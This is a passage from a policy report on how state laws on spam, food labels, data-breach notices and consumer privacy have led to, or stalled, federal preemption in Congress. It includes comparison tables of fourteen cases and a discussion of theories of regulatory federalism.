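Both state rules were also hard to follow in just one state. Marketers could not tell which email addresses belonged to Californians, and food companies would have needed separate packages and deliveries for Vermont. Food companies could comply nationwide by printing a few words on every package. But marketers that asked everyone for consent would have lost most of the strangers they hoped to turn into customers, which helps explain why they went to Congress rather than adopt California's rule nationwide.

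Finally, Congress had substitutes that cost companies little, an unsubscribe link for spam and a QR code for genetically modified food. Each let members vote for something that resembled the state law, and in both cases large numbers from both parties did.

### Did the states make things worse?

Critics of state action can point out that California and Vermont lost their laws and other states lost the power to pass similar ones. Whether the two states made things worse overall depends on what Congress would have done if neither had acted.

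On spam, Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004) recounts that Congress had failed to pass dozens of proposals before California's law forced marketers to ask for a federal law. This account probably overstates California's role. Marketers had been seeking federal legislation since 2002, the bill that became CAN-SPAM dated from April 2003, and no senator voted against it that October. Congress would probably have passed a spam law within a few years anyway. California's law made a federal one more urgent and gave marketers a stronger reason to insist on preemption.

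CAN-SPAM was better than no law, and it gave people in the dozen or so states without spam laws a right to unsubscribe. For Californians it was worse, at least on paper, than SB 186, the state law it displaced. SB 186 would have stopped much unwanted advertising from law-abiding companies but done less about fraudulent senders who were already breaking the law.

Vermont had a clearer effect on national policy. The 2015 House bill, which would have banned state labels without making disclosure compulsory, shows what Congress might have passed without pressure from the state. The compromise required some disclosure. But by then several large manufacturers had agreed to print Vermont's wording on packages across the country, and the federal law removed their obligation to use it. Campaigners for labels therefore ended up with more than they had before Vermont acted, but less than they had in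 July 2016. If the department drops the exemption for refined ingredients in 2028, the federal standard will cover much of the food that Vermont's law covered more than eleven years earlier.

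## The California Consumer Privacy Act and the federal bills to replace it

Congress overrode California's spam law before the state could enforce it. Since 2019 it has also tried to replace the state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, but has not yet succeeded. California had earlier passed a narrower law on data breaches, which every other state copied.

### Breach notices

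In 2002 California passed the first law requiring organizations to warn people about stolen personal data. The law took effect in July 2003 and applied when an unauthorized person obtained a Californian's unencrypted name together with a sensitive detail, such as a Social Security number or a bank account number with its password.

California's breach-notification law became widely known in early 2005 through ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records to businesses. Criminals posing as legitimate customers had bought records on people across the country. ChoicePoint first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because no other state required it to notify residents. After attorneys general in other states protested, it notified about 110,000 more people. Other legislatures then began to copy California's law, and in 2018 Alabama and South Dakota became the last two states to do so.

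Businesses asked Congress for a single federal rule on breach notification, but Congress passed only a narrower one for health records, in 2009. Companies adapted to the state laws. A company that has lost data on customers across the country gains little by notifying only some of them, so it usually notifies them all. The remaining differences between state laws mostly add legal work. For example, Massachusetts forbids companies to describe the nature of the breach in the notification letter, while California requires a general description.

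### A ballot initiative and a one-week law

The 2018 act began as a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million on a measure to give Californians control over the data that companies held about them. He collected about 629,000 signatures. Google, Facebook and three large telecommunications companies each gave $200,000 to the campaign against it. Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April 2018, after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users.

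California's legislature generally cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the law allows it. Mactaggart's measure would have required a 70% vote in each chamber to amend it, and it would have let people sue companies for violations. He offered to withdraw it if the governor signed an acceptable privacy law by June 28, the last day for taking a measure off the ballot. Legislators wrote one in about a week and passed it unanimously, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on the deadline. The companies disliked both options but preferred an ordinary statute, because they could lobby to change it later and it allowed far fewer lawsuits.

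The act took effect in January 2020. It applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $25 million in annual revenue, handle data on large numbers of Californians, or earn at least half their revenue from selling personal data. Californians gained the right to:

- find out what data a company has collected about them, and obtain a copy;
- have the company delete it, with exceptions;
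- stop the company from selling it;
- use these rights without losing service or, in most cases, paying more.

At first only the attorney general could enforce most of the act. Individuals could sue only over certain data breaches, for $100 to $750 each.

Business groups spent 2019 asking the legislature to narrow the act before it took effect. Mactaggart responded with a second initiative, Proposition 24, which about 56% of voters approved in November 2020. It let people correct their data, restrict the use of sensitive information, and stop companies from sharing their data for targeted advertising even when no one paid for it. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes rules, audits companies and fines them. The legislature may amend the law by simple majority only in ways that further the initiative's purpose, but Congress can still override the law.

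California added to its law in 2023 with an act covering data brokers, companies that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. In January 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency opened a website where Californians can tell every registered broker to delete their data with one request. More than 280,000 people used it in the first few months, according to the agency's letter to Congress, *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026).

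### What other states copied

By November 2026, 23 states had general privacy laws, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), a release from a technology trade association. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed theirs that year. But most of these states did not copy California. At a House hearing in June 2026, the software industry's witness, Kate Goodloe, said that 21 of the 22 laws then on the books, all but California's, shared the "same core structure" (LaCasse, *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*).

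The other structure comes from a 2019 Washington State bill that failed. Virginia passed a version in 2021. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger privacy laws, told the same hearing that technology companies had written the original model and that an industry lobbyist had urged a Virginia legislator to introduce it (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*). Fitzgerald opposes these laws, but their supporters agree that business likes them. The US Chamber of Commerce calls the model the "Consensus Privacy Approach" and wants Congress to adopt it.

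| | California's law today | Virginia's law as passed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | Only over certain data breaches | None |
| Opt-out signals | Companies must obey a browser setting that tells every website not to sell or share the user's data. | No requirement |
| Limits on data | Companies may collect, use, keep and share only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, for purposes a consumer would reasonably expect. | Companies may collect only what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. |
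| Sensitive data, such as health or religion | People may tell a company to limit its use. | Companies need consent first. |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and a dedicated agency | Attorney general, who must first give the company 30 days to fix the problem |

California's and Virginia's laws differ less on private lawsuits than one might expect from the long argument in Congress, and Virginia's is stricter about sensitive data. The more important difference is in their limits on data collection. Under Virginia's wording, a company can expand what it may collect by listing more purposes in its privacy policy. Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces a law with similar wording, called this an "exploitable standard" in a report that Fitzgerald quotes.

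Opt-out signals also matter a lot in practice, because without them a person who wants to stop the sale of their data must separately ask each company that holds it, and there may be hundreds.

Several states that began with Virginia's model have since moved closer to California's or adopted even stricter rules. Eleven of them now require companies to obey opt-out signals. Maryland lets a company collect only the data it needs to provide the product or service a customer has requested, and bans all sales of sensitive data. Virginia itself has banned the sale of some sensitive data. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) describes further amendments in Connecticut, Delaware and New Hampshire, and a relatively expansive Vermont law that begins in 2028.

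Not every state has moved this way. *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, an analysis by the research group Future of Privacy Forum, places Alabama's new law among the narrowest in the country, alongside those of Iowa, Utah, Kentucky and Tennessee.

### Did companies extend California's rights to everyone?

Some companies extended rights in California's act to people outside the state. In November 2019 Microsoft promised customers throughout the United States the act's core rights. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, let users everywhere delete data that the browser had sent to the company. Neither company depended mainly on selling personal data or targeted advertising, so extending these rights cost them relatively little.

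Facebook, which does depend on advertising, took a narrower approach. In July 2020 it introduced a setting called Limited Data Use, which restricted how it processed data about people in California. It later extended the setting to other states as their own laws took effect.

The dispute over federal legislation offers some indirect evidence of what the typical company does, which these examples do not show. Businesses complain about the cost of following many different state laws, but they would have less reason to complain if most of them applied the strictest state's rules to everyone. Privacy groups warn that a federal law would take rights away from residents of particular states, which assumes that companies grant those rights state by state.

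Opt-out signals have probably spread furthest, because browsers and websites need the same software wherever the user lives. From January 2027 California will require browsers to offer the signal to Californians, and a browser maker may find it easier to include the setting for everyone. But websites can check a visitor's location and ignore signals from visitors in states that do not require a response. They have more to gain from this than a company has from not sending breach notices to residents of other states, because ignoring the signal lets them keep selling the visitor's data, while skipping a notice saves only the cost of a letter.

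### From rival drafts to a near miss in 2022

California's act led many companies to support a federal privacy law, another case of defensive preemption. In September 2019, 51 chief executives signed a Business Roundtable letter asking Congress for a national law that would override state ones. That November, the leading members of the Senate Commerce Committee released rival drafts. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed minimum standards that states could exceed and let individuals sue, while Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, proposed a national standard that states could not exceed, with no private lawsuits. Later bills have combined these elements in different ways.

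| | American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | House leaders of both parties on privacy | A Senate Democrat and a House Republican | House Republicans only |
| State laws displaced | Those "covered by" the bill, with a list of exceptions | The same approach | Any that "relates to" the bill |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, with limits | Yes, with limits | No |
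| Limits on data | What a company needs for the requested product or another permitted purpose | The same approach | What a company needs for purposes it discloses |
| Furthest point reached | Committee approval, 53–2 | Subcommittee approval | Subcommittee hearing |

The 2022 bill came from Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, its senior Republican. Democrats agreed to override most state privacy laws, and Republicans agreed to allow private lawsuits. People could sue for their actual losses or for a court order to stop a violation, but not for a fixed sum per violation. The bill preserved state breach-notice laws and an Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans. It also let California's privacy agency enforce the federal rules.

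The committee approved the bill in July 2022, with only two California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, voting against it. The privacy agency's board voted that year to oppose any federal bill that would preempt Californians' rights under the state act. On September 1 the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco, said the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's laws, and she never brought it to a floor vote. Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate committee, also declined to support it, saying its enforcement provisions were too weak.

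California's objection was debatable on substance. EPIC disliked the preemption clause but supported the bill, because it judged the federal rules largely stronger than existing state laws. The bill's limits on data were stricter than California's, and Maryland later copied them into its own law. California had a better argument about future rules, since the bill would have stopped it from tightening them as technology changed.

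### The canceled vote of 2024

Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act, which kept the main elements of the 2022 compromise. Civil rights groups withdrew their backing in June after a new draft dropped protections against discrimination by algorithms. House Republican leaders also objected to the bill. The Energy and Commerce Committee was due to vote on June 27, but McMorris Rodgers, who now chaired it, canceled the session minutes before it was to begin.

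Business groups wanted the bill to preempt more state law. Like the railroad safety statute, it would have displaced state rules "covered by" the federal ones, a phrase the Supreme Court has read narrowly. Crenshaw (2026), in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, argues that under that wording Congress would have had to write a federal counterpart for every state obligation it wanted to displace. States could also have passed new requirements on points the federal law did not address.

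### The SECURE Data Act

In February 2025 Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's new Republican chair, set up a working group of nine Republicans to write another bill. John Joyce of Pennsylvania, who led the group, introduced the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413, on April 22, 2026. Democrats did not help draft it, and it has no Senate companion bill. The text draws largely on Kentucky's privacy law, one of the narrower state laws modeled on Virginia's.

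The bill would give people throughout the country the right to see, correct and delete their data, and to opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. The bill goes beyond most state laws in some respects. It would create a national register of data brokers and require a parent's consent before a company processes data about anyone under 16.

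In return, states could not enforce any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", wording much like the broad clause in the airline statute. FPF concludes that this wording could displace the general state privacy laws, California's data-broker deletion tool, Illinois's biometric law and a Washington State law on health data. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Pallone told the June hearing the bill would also invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, civil rights and breach notices. If he is right, the bill could undo the breach-notice laws of all fifty states as well as the 2018 act.

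Pallone interprets the federal bill as an opponent of it, and FPF notes that companies would have to challenge state laws one at a time in court. Parts of California's act might survive because it protects job applicants and employees, whom the federal bill doesn't cover.

The federal replacement would be weaker than California's law in several ways. It sets no limit on how long a company may keep data, and it lets companies charge for, or ignore, a person's third request in a year. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to study whether opt-out signals are feasible, but does not require companies to obey them. California's privacy agency would lose its enforcement role, and only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the federal law. They would first have to give a company 45 days to fix any violation.

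Fitzgerald's claim, reported by LaCasse, that the bill is "weaker than the weakest state law" is an overstatement. FPF points out that the bill limits data collection, which the laws of Iowa and Utah do not, and forbids discriminatory uses of data, which Utah's does not. But it would still clearly give Californians and Marylanders weaker protection than their own state laws do.

### After the June hearing

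Members divided mostly along party lines at the June 3 hearing, but two Republicans questioned how the bill handles consent. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to ask permission before sharing anyone's data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted to scrolling past online terms and clicking "yes". Eighteen state attorneys general and California's privacy agency announced their opposition the same day. The committee had not scheduled a subcommittee vote, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

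Later that month, leading House members agreed to add privacy and data-broker provisions to a bill on children's internet safety, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Congress has found it easier to pass privacy laws on narrow subjects than a general one. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* cites a count of 49 federal privacy proposals in the current Congress, of which two had become law by September. Those two laws cover intimate images posted without consent and mortgage applicants' personal data.

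By late September the general bill was unlikely to pass in 2026. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of any comprehensive law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small" and that no bipartisan bill had real momentum. The SECURE Data Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but they would still need sixty votes in the Senate.

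### One national law or a federal floor

House Republicans' strongest argument for a federal law is that it would help people outside California. Gus Bilirakis of Florida, who chaired the June hearing, said that whether Americans' data is protected depends entirely on which state they live in. More than half the states still have no general privacy law, and even a fairly weak federal statute would give their residents rights they now lack.

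Industry's main argument is cost. Crenshaw cites a 2022 estimate that separate state laws could cost the economy $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. That estimate assumes all fifty states have their own laws, but so far 23 do, and nearly all of those laws follow the same model. Crenshaw also cites a cost of $4.8 billion over ten years for California's new rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. But that is the cost of one strict law, and an equally strict federal law would impose it too.

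However, the complaint about differences between states has become more persuasive. Goodloe told the hearing that states had passed about 30 amendments to their privacy laws, so that even the shared model risked "unraveling". A large company can afford lawyers to follow these changes, but Ashli Watts, the president of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, said that most small businesses cannot. Many state laws exempt companies that handle data on few residents, but states have started to lower those thresholds.

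California's privacy agency instead wants a federal law that sets minimum protections and lets states add stronger ones. It lists at least ten federal privacy laws that already allow this, including those on medical records, video rentals and drivers' records. The agency argues that states can respond sooner to new kinds of harm, and that California's stricter rules have not stopped the state from building one of the world's largest economies. The federal precedents are more mixed than this list suggests. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is on the list but bars state rules on several subjects, and the CAN-SPAM Act displaced California's rule requiring consent for commercial email.

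A floor would also leave businesses with the problem they want Congress to solve, since California could still demand more. Fitzgerald replies that most states would have no reason to add to a strong enough floor. She points out that several federal privacy laws have set floors without prompting many new state laws. This is plausible for most states, but California has repeatedly amended or extended its privacy law and would probably continue to do so.

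Leading Democrats in Congress have been more open to preemption than the California agency. Pallone sponsored the 2022 bill, which would have stopped states from setting stricter rules, and said in June 2026 that he still hoped for a similar compromise. He accepts preemption if the federal rules are strong enough and people can enforce them.

### Why preemption and lawsuits block every bill

The two disputes are hard to settle separately. If Congress removes state laws and state privacy regulators, more depends on who enforces the federal rules. Democrats and privacy groups doubt that the FTC and attorneys general will pursue individual complaints, such as a company's refusal to delete one person's data, so they ask for a right to sue in exchange for accepting preemption.

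Companies see that right as the most dangerous part of any bill. Illinois lets people sue over the misuse of fingerprints and face scans for at least $1,000 per violation, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. Crenshaw counts more than 4,000 lawsuits that use old wiretapping laws against ordinary website tracking tools, and says lawyers gain far more from such cases than consumers do. The compromise of 2022 and 2024 addressed part of this fear by ruling out fixed damages per violation. Business groups still objected because a company can face high legal costs even when damages are small.

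State laws have given companies little reason to change their minds. No general state privacy law lets people sue over ordinary violations. The 2022 compromise would have replaced many of these laws with one federal law that allowed private lawsuits. A company may reasonably prefer the state laws, even if it dislikes the paperwork of complying with each one. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero note in *SECURE Data Act* that the drafters of the 2026 bill defend its lack of private lawsuits by pointing to the state laws.

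California's representatives have little reason to compromise either, because their constituents keep the state act if a bill fails. In 2022 Californians held about a fifth of the Democratic seats in the House, as well as the speakership. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some earlier bills failed partly because lawmakers from California and other states opposed preempting their states' laws. The people who would gain most from a federal law live in states without a privacy law of their own, but they have not organized around the issue as the companies and California have.

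### What California has gained from the stalemate

The stalemate has been a success for Californians. They have kept their rights for nearly seven years, under presidents of both parties, and have gained an agency and a deletion tool that a federal ceiling might have prevented or removed. The 2018 act also put privacy on the agenda in other states. It is hard to say how many would have acted without it, but California's law came first and gave business groups a reason to offer legislatures a milder alternative.

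The act has done much less to set a national standard. Nearly half the states now give people the right to see and delete their data, but far fewer have adopted California's wider limits on what companies may do with data or created a dedicated regulator. The breach-notice law was more successful. All fifty states adopted its central requirement, and no later administration in Washington has undone it.

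The spread of Virginia's model has also changed the negotiations in Congress. Fitzgerald recalls that in earlier talks both parties tried to write a bill stronger than the strongest state law. By 2026 House Republicans could point to about twenty state laws, signed by governors of both parties, and present a narrow version of them as the national consensus. If a bill like theirs passes, California will lose much of its law, and the national standard will be closer to Kentucky's. In the 27 states with no general privacy law, residents depend mainly on narrower laws and on what each company chooses to offer.

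## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the fourteen cases below, at least part of the affected industry came to favor some kind of federal rule, but Congress passed a nationwide one in only seven. The cases are ordered by outcome. Years are counted from when the leading state adopted its rule, or when the first state sued over tobacco, until a federal law, a federal regulation, the national settlement or the last state's law.

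| Outcome | Rule | Leading state | States acting before Congress | Who sought a federal rule | Years to a national rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal adoption, state power kept | Car smog limits | California, 1964 | 1, while New York, Pennsylvania and others considered limits | Carmakers and federal health officials | 1 |
| Federal adoption, state power kept | Car greenhouse-gas limits | California, 2002 | California, with others ready to copy it | Carmakers, as part of a joint program | 8 |
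| Federal adoption, state power kept | Tobacco sale age of 21 | Hawaii, 2015 | 19 | Health groups, Altria and Juul | 4 |
| Federal adoption, state power ended | Nutrition labels | Bills in many states, late 1980s | Many considered bills | Food manufacturers | A few |
| Federal adoption, state power ended | Appliance efficiency | California, 1976 | 6 | Manufacturers and NRDC | 11 |
| Spread by copying | Fire-safe cigarettes | New York, 2000 | 50 | Philip Morris and Representative Markey | 11 |
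| Spread by copying | Breach notices | California, 2002 | 50 | Business groups | 16 |
| Spread by copying | Tobacco marketing limits | Mississippi, 1994 | About 40 had sued by mid-1997 | Cigarette makers and attorneys general | 4 |
| Weaker federal law | Cigarette warnings | New York and others, 1964–65 | Several had begun work | Cigarette makers | About 1 |
| Weaker federal law | Consent for advertising email | California, 2003 | About 37 had some spam law | Direct marketers | Less than 1 |
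| Weaker federal law | Labels for genetically modified food | Vermont, 2014 | 1, plus 2 with conditional laws | Food manufacturers | 2 |
| Stalemate | Carbon caps | California, 2006 | 11, with 12 more planning markets | Environmental groups and some large companies | None |
| Stalemate | Charges for climate damage | Vermont, 2024 | 2 | Oil companies, for immunity | None |
| Stalemate | General privacy rights | California, 2018 | 23 | Business groups | None |

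The next table shows what each effort produced.

| Rule | National version compared with the state's | What states may still do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car smog limits | Close, after a lag of one to five years for most limits | California may seek waivers, and other states may copy it. | Federal limits apply. Congress canceled a smog waiver for truck engines in 2025. |
| Car greenhouse-gas limits | Equivalent at first, then weaker | The same, if the waivers survive | EPA repealed the federal limits in February. Older waivers are in court. |
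| Tobacco sale age of 21 | The same | Adopt stricter sales rules | In force |
| Nutrition labels | Tough | Enforce the federal rules but not change them | In force |
| Appliance efficiency | Strict, with scheduled reviews | Regulate products that have no federal standard | In force, but Congress canceled three newer standards in 2025. |
| Fire-safe cigarettes | The same test | Set their own rules | In force in all fifty states |
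| Breach notices | The same central duty | Set their own details | In force in all fifty states |
| Tobacco marketing limits | Stricter than states could have imposed by law | Enforce the settlement | In force, with no end date |
| Cigarette warnings | Milder than the FTC's proposal | Regulate sales, and limit where advertisements appear | The federal ceiling on labels remains. |
| Consent for advertising email | Much weaker | Ban deceptive email | The federal act remains in force. |
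| Labels for genetically modified food | Weaker | Nothing that differs from the federal rule | A judge has ordered a rewrite before 2028. |
| Carbon caps | None | Run their own markets | California's market runs to 2045. |
| Charges for climate damage | None | Disputed | Two judges have ruled against New York's law. |
| General privacy rights | None | Pass their own laws | The latest federal bill lapses in early January unless Congress passes it. |

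Some of these cases fit their group loosely. The greenhouse-gas limits for cars moved into stalemate when EPA repealed them. The tobacco settlement spread through lawsuits and a contract, and states copied only the supporting laws. The appliance act allows waivers, but California failed to get one for washing machines.

### Why companies turn to Congress

In 1985 the legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that inconsistent state rules lead companies to lobby for uniform federal ones. According to DeShazo and Freeman's *Timing and form of federal regulation* (2007), the evidence for this came from the first major federal air pollution laws. Carmakers and the soft coal industry had wanted national standards because they feared state laws that were both stricter and inconsistent.

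The theory is a good description of what companies ask for. Appliance makers negotiated national standards soon after the theory appeared, and food manufacturers later sought federal laws on nutrition labels and genetically modified food. These cases are better evidence than the car industry's request in the 1960s, because that request helped inspire the theory. The tobacco sale age of 21 fits less well, because shops rather than manufacturers had to apply different ages in different states, and Altria had its own reasons for supporting the change.

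But the theory doesn't explain when companies succeed. Businesses also asked Congress for a national law on breach notices and another on privacy, but Congress passed neither.

DeShazo and Freeman try to explain the timing by considering advocates as well as industry. Advocates are also dissatisfied with state rules, which cover only part of the problem. When both groups turn to Congress, they reach what DeShazo and Freeman call a "regulatory sweet spot". The appliance negotiations of 1986 are a good example, because manufacturers wanted relief from state standards while NRDC wanted limits that the Department of Energy could not avoid.

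Their own case study turned out less well. They expected Congress to pass climate legislation with a national carbon market soon. The House passed such a bill in 2009, so they were right about the form, but the Senate never voted on it. Companies and environmental groups could agree that Congress should act and still disagree about what it should pass.

The threat to state powers probably did not defeat the carbon bills, since the main restriction on states was a temporary pause in their carbon markets. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, a research group, states could even have retired federal allowances, so that their extra cuts would lower total national emissions instead of freeing permits for polluters elsewhere.

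*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* offers a different explanation, based on competition between states. On this account, older industrial states supported federal air standards because they were already moving toward regulation and wanted less developed states to bear similar costs. A carbon cap could not attract the same support because most states would have lost from it in the short and medium term. The theory fits the opposition of Democrats from coal and industrial states in 2009, but it explains little about the cases involving consumer products such as email or cigarettes.

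### When one market sets the standard

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term "California effect". Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, describe the effect as the tendency of environmental product standards to rise toward those of large, strict markets. Companies' decisions to sell one version of a product everywhere are only part of Vogel's theory.

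According to the theory, a company that redesigns its product to sell in a strict market then has reasons to want the same standard at home, because one design is cheaper to produce and competitors that have not redesigned theirs will face new costs. German carmakers in the 1980s already built cars that could meet American limits, which strengthened the German government's campaign for stricter limits in the European Community. Perkins and Neumayer also found that developing countries tended to have stricter car standards if they exported cars and parts to countries with strict standards.

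Vogel told NPR (2022) that California's car standards were the prime example of the California effect. Standards did rise elsewhere, as the theory predicts, but not in the way it describes, because federal regulators did much of the copying. The spread of California's early appliance limits fits the theory's explanation better.

Market size also explains less than the theory suggests. Cigarette makers at first produced a separate version for New York, while several food companies adopted Vermont's label nationwide even though Vermont is a small market. According to Evans (2018), in *Book Review*, Vogel's *California Greenin'* emphasizes government capacity as well as market size. California had agencies and research programs that could develop rules worth copying.

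Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, tested whether other states followed California on pollution more generally. Using data on pollution-control costs from 1977 to 1994, they found "at best a minor role for California", even among its neighbors. This suggests that the effect is much weaker outside product standards. It does not refute Vogel's claim about cars, because overall pollution costs also reflect rules for factories, which a company can follow in one state without changing what it sells in another.

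Even for products, the incentive to sell one version in every state can disappear. *Curbing Emissions*, a study of the car market, notes that the first Trump administration's plan to freeze federal standards threatened to make carmakers offer different models in different states. The wider the gap between two standards, the more companies gain from selling the cheaper version wherever the law allows it.

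### Repeated exchange and reluctant legislators

Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, describes a pattern in which federal law gives one state or group of states special power to regulate, while holding it to national standards. State and federal governments then take turns tightening the rules. Carlson counts at least nine rounds of car emission standards that began this way.

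Carlson's other example began with Congress, which in 1990 created a national market for sulfur dioxide allowances and set up a commission of northeastern states to deal with ozone. Those states adopted the market approach to limit nitrogen oxides, and companies left between 11% and 20% of their allowances unused each year from 1999 to 2002. EPA then extended the program to eleven more states. The northeastern states later used what they had learned to design their carbon market.

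Elliott and colleagues described how state laws lead to federal ones. Carlson argues that federal law can also create the expertise that makes ambitious state laws possible, and that neither California's greenhouse-gas limits for cars nor the northeastern carbon market would have existed without it. This seems right for the car limits, which depended on the waiver, but most of the other cases didn't involve a state with special status under federal law. New York had no such status when it wrote its fire standard for cigarettes, nor did California when it wrote its privacy law.

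Carlson suggested giving California special status for appliances too. But the federal appliance laws of 1988 and 1992 show that the exchange between states and the federal government can continue without it, as long as Congress leaves some products open to state regulation. Relying on one favored state also has a drawback, because if California loses its waiver for a car standard, other states can no longer enforce their copies of that standard.

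Hills (2007) argues in *Against Preemption* that members of Congress would rather help constituents and avoid divisive questions by leaving them to agencies. A state law that burdens business can force such a question onto the agenda, because the affected companies will ask Congress to override it. Hills therefore wants courts to be slow to infer preemption. If companies can't get it from a judge, they have to seek it in Congress, where their opponents can publicize the dispute.

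The spam and food-label cases fit this account closely. Privacy fits it in part, since business groups have kept the subject before Congress since 2019 without getting a law. Hills predicts that Congress will debate an issue, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will legislate. State campaigns do not always lead to an open debate, however. For example, Congress raised the tobacco sale age as part of a large spending law.

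An essay in Democracy, a political journal, argues almost the opposite, that state action gives national politicians an excuse to avoid difficult compromises. This may help explain why California's representatives have been willing to let federal privacy bills fail.

### Choosing the moment

In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Fu and Phillips-Robins find three main reasons Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies: to keep conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for the country, and to use federal expertise, especially on national security.

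The wish for uniform rules explains the federal laws on car smog, nutrition labels and appliances. Concern about one state's influence fits Vermont's food labels and largely fits California's email rule. Federal expertise matters more in fields such as nuclear safety and medical devices than in any of the fourteen cases. On cars, California's regulator often knew more than EPA about what manufacturers could achieve. The tobacco sale age of 21 fits none of the three reasons well, because Congress was extending a stricter state rule to places that lacked it.

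Fu and Phillips-Robins add that differences between state laws are not enough to justify preemption. Congress should preempt state laws only if the industry also operates in a truly national market, where the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. They find that Congress usually supplies a federal rule when it displaces state ones, and seldom takes over a whole policy area. They also warn that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, so companies that ask for one may not get lighter regulation.

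The cases suggest that the best time for federal action is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are firmly established. Cars in 1967 and appliances in 1987 were at this stage. Fire-safe cigarettes and breach notices suggest that a federal law would add little once enough states have acted.

Spam does not fit this theory well. About 37 states had spam laws by the fall of 2003, many more than had regulated appliances in 1987, but Congress still overrode most of those laws within weeks. So the number of states with laws does not show whether those laws are established. Political support seems to matter more. California's members of Congress defended their state's car standards in 1967 and opposed the privacy bill in 2022, but no senator voted against the spam bill in October 2003.

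Bullock argues that American governments have always divided authority over important technologies in stages. Cities regulated electricity at first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate transmission and wholesale prices and left retail sales to the states. A few years after the first flight, nobody could have sensibly decided who should regulate airport noise, because modern airports did not yet exist.

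Tobacco followed this pattern from 1965 to 2009, and car and appliance laws also changed in stages.

Bullock adds that Congress has invariably decided how it wants to regulate before it preempts. The appliance and food-label cases complicate this claim. Congress preempted state appliance standards before any binding federal ones existed. In 2016 it chose to require disclosure for genetically modified food, but it preempted state labels before the Department of Agriculture had written the details. Bullock recommends that preemption be no broader than the federal policy that accompanies it, which would have prevented the problem with appliances but not necessarily the one with food labels.

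The historical pattern also reveals little about who will gain. Strong standards, weak ones and repeals can all arrive in stages.

### What seems to decide the outcome

Whether a state's rule spreads depends largely on whether companies find it cheaper to obey the strict rule everywhere or to maintain separate versions. Many companies found it easier to follow one rule everywhere for cigarette paper and for breach notices, which helped both rules spread without action by Congress.

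Email marketers could do neither, so they went to Congress. Companies affected by privacy and climate laws have more reason to tolerate differences between states, because websites can treat visitors from different states differently and a power plant stays in one state. Efforts to set national rules in both fields have ended in stalemate.

High costs lead an industry to seek a federal law, but they do not determine how strict that law will be. Appliance makers accepted strict national standards after a court rejected the federal decision to have none, and food manufacturers accepted compulsory disclosure after a voluntary bill failed. Email marketers faced no similar obstacle to a weak law. An industry that wants a federal rule may still prefer a weak one, so advocates of strict rules do best when someone can block the weak version.

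Each additional state with the same rule usually improves that position, because it adds to the cost of separate versions and may add defenders in Congress. But the states have to copy the strict rule, and most did not copy California's privacy law. Plans to copy a rule also help less than laws in force, as the collapse of the planned carbon markets showed.

The form of preemption then determines whether states can raise the standard. The Center for American Progress, a progressive research group, cites the Clean Air Act as a model in which states may go beyond a federal baseline, but for new cars only California can write stricter standards. That exception still allowed decades of tightening. A federal ceiling can also be strong, as the appliance standards show, but advocates must rely on Congress or a federal agency to improve it.

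Finally, whether a rule lasts depends partly on who can undo it. All seven federal statutes are still in force, although Congress has amended several and the second Trump administration is trying to loosen the appliance standards. The greenhouse-gas limits for cars, which rested on an agency's finding, are no longer in force. A statute protects weak rules as well as strong ones. The CAN-SPAM Act has outlasted four changes of party in the White House, as a stricter one might have.

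Rules based on fifty state laws are hard to repeal one by one, but Congress could override them all at once. The tobacco settlement is more secure than the car waivers because it does not depend on a federal agency.

### What fourteen cases cannot settle

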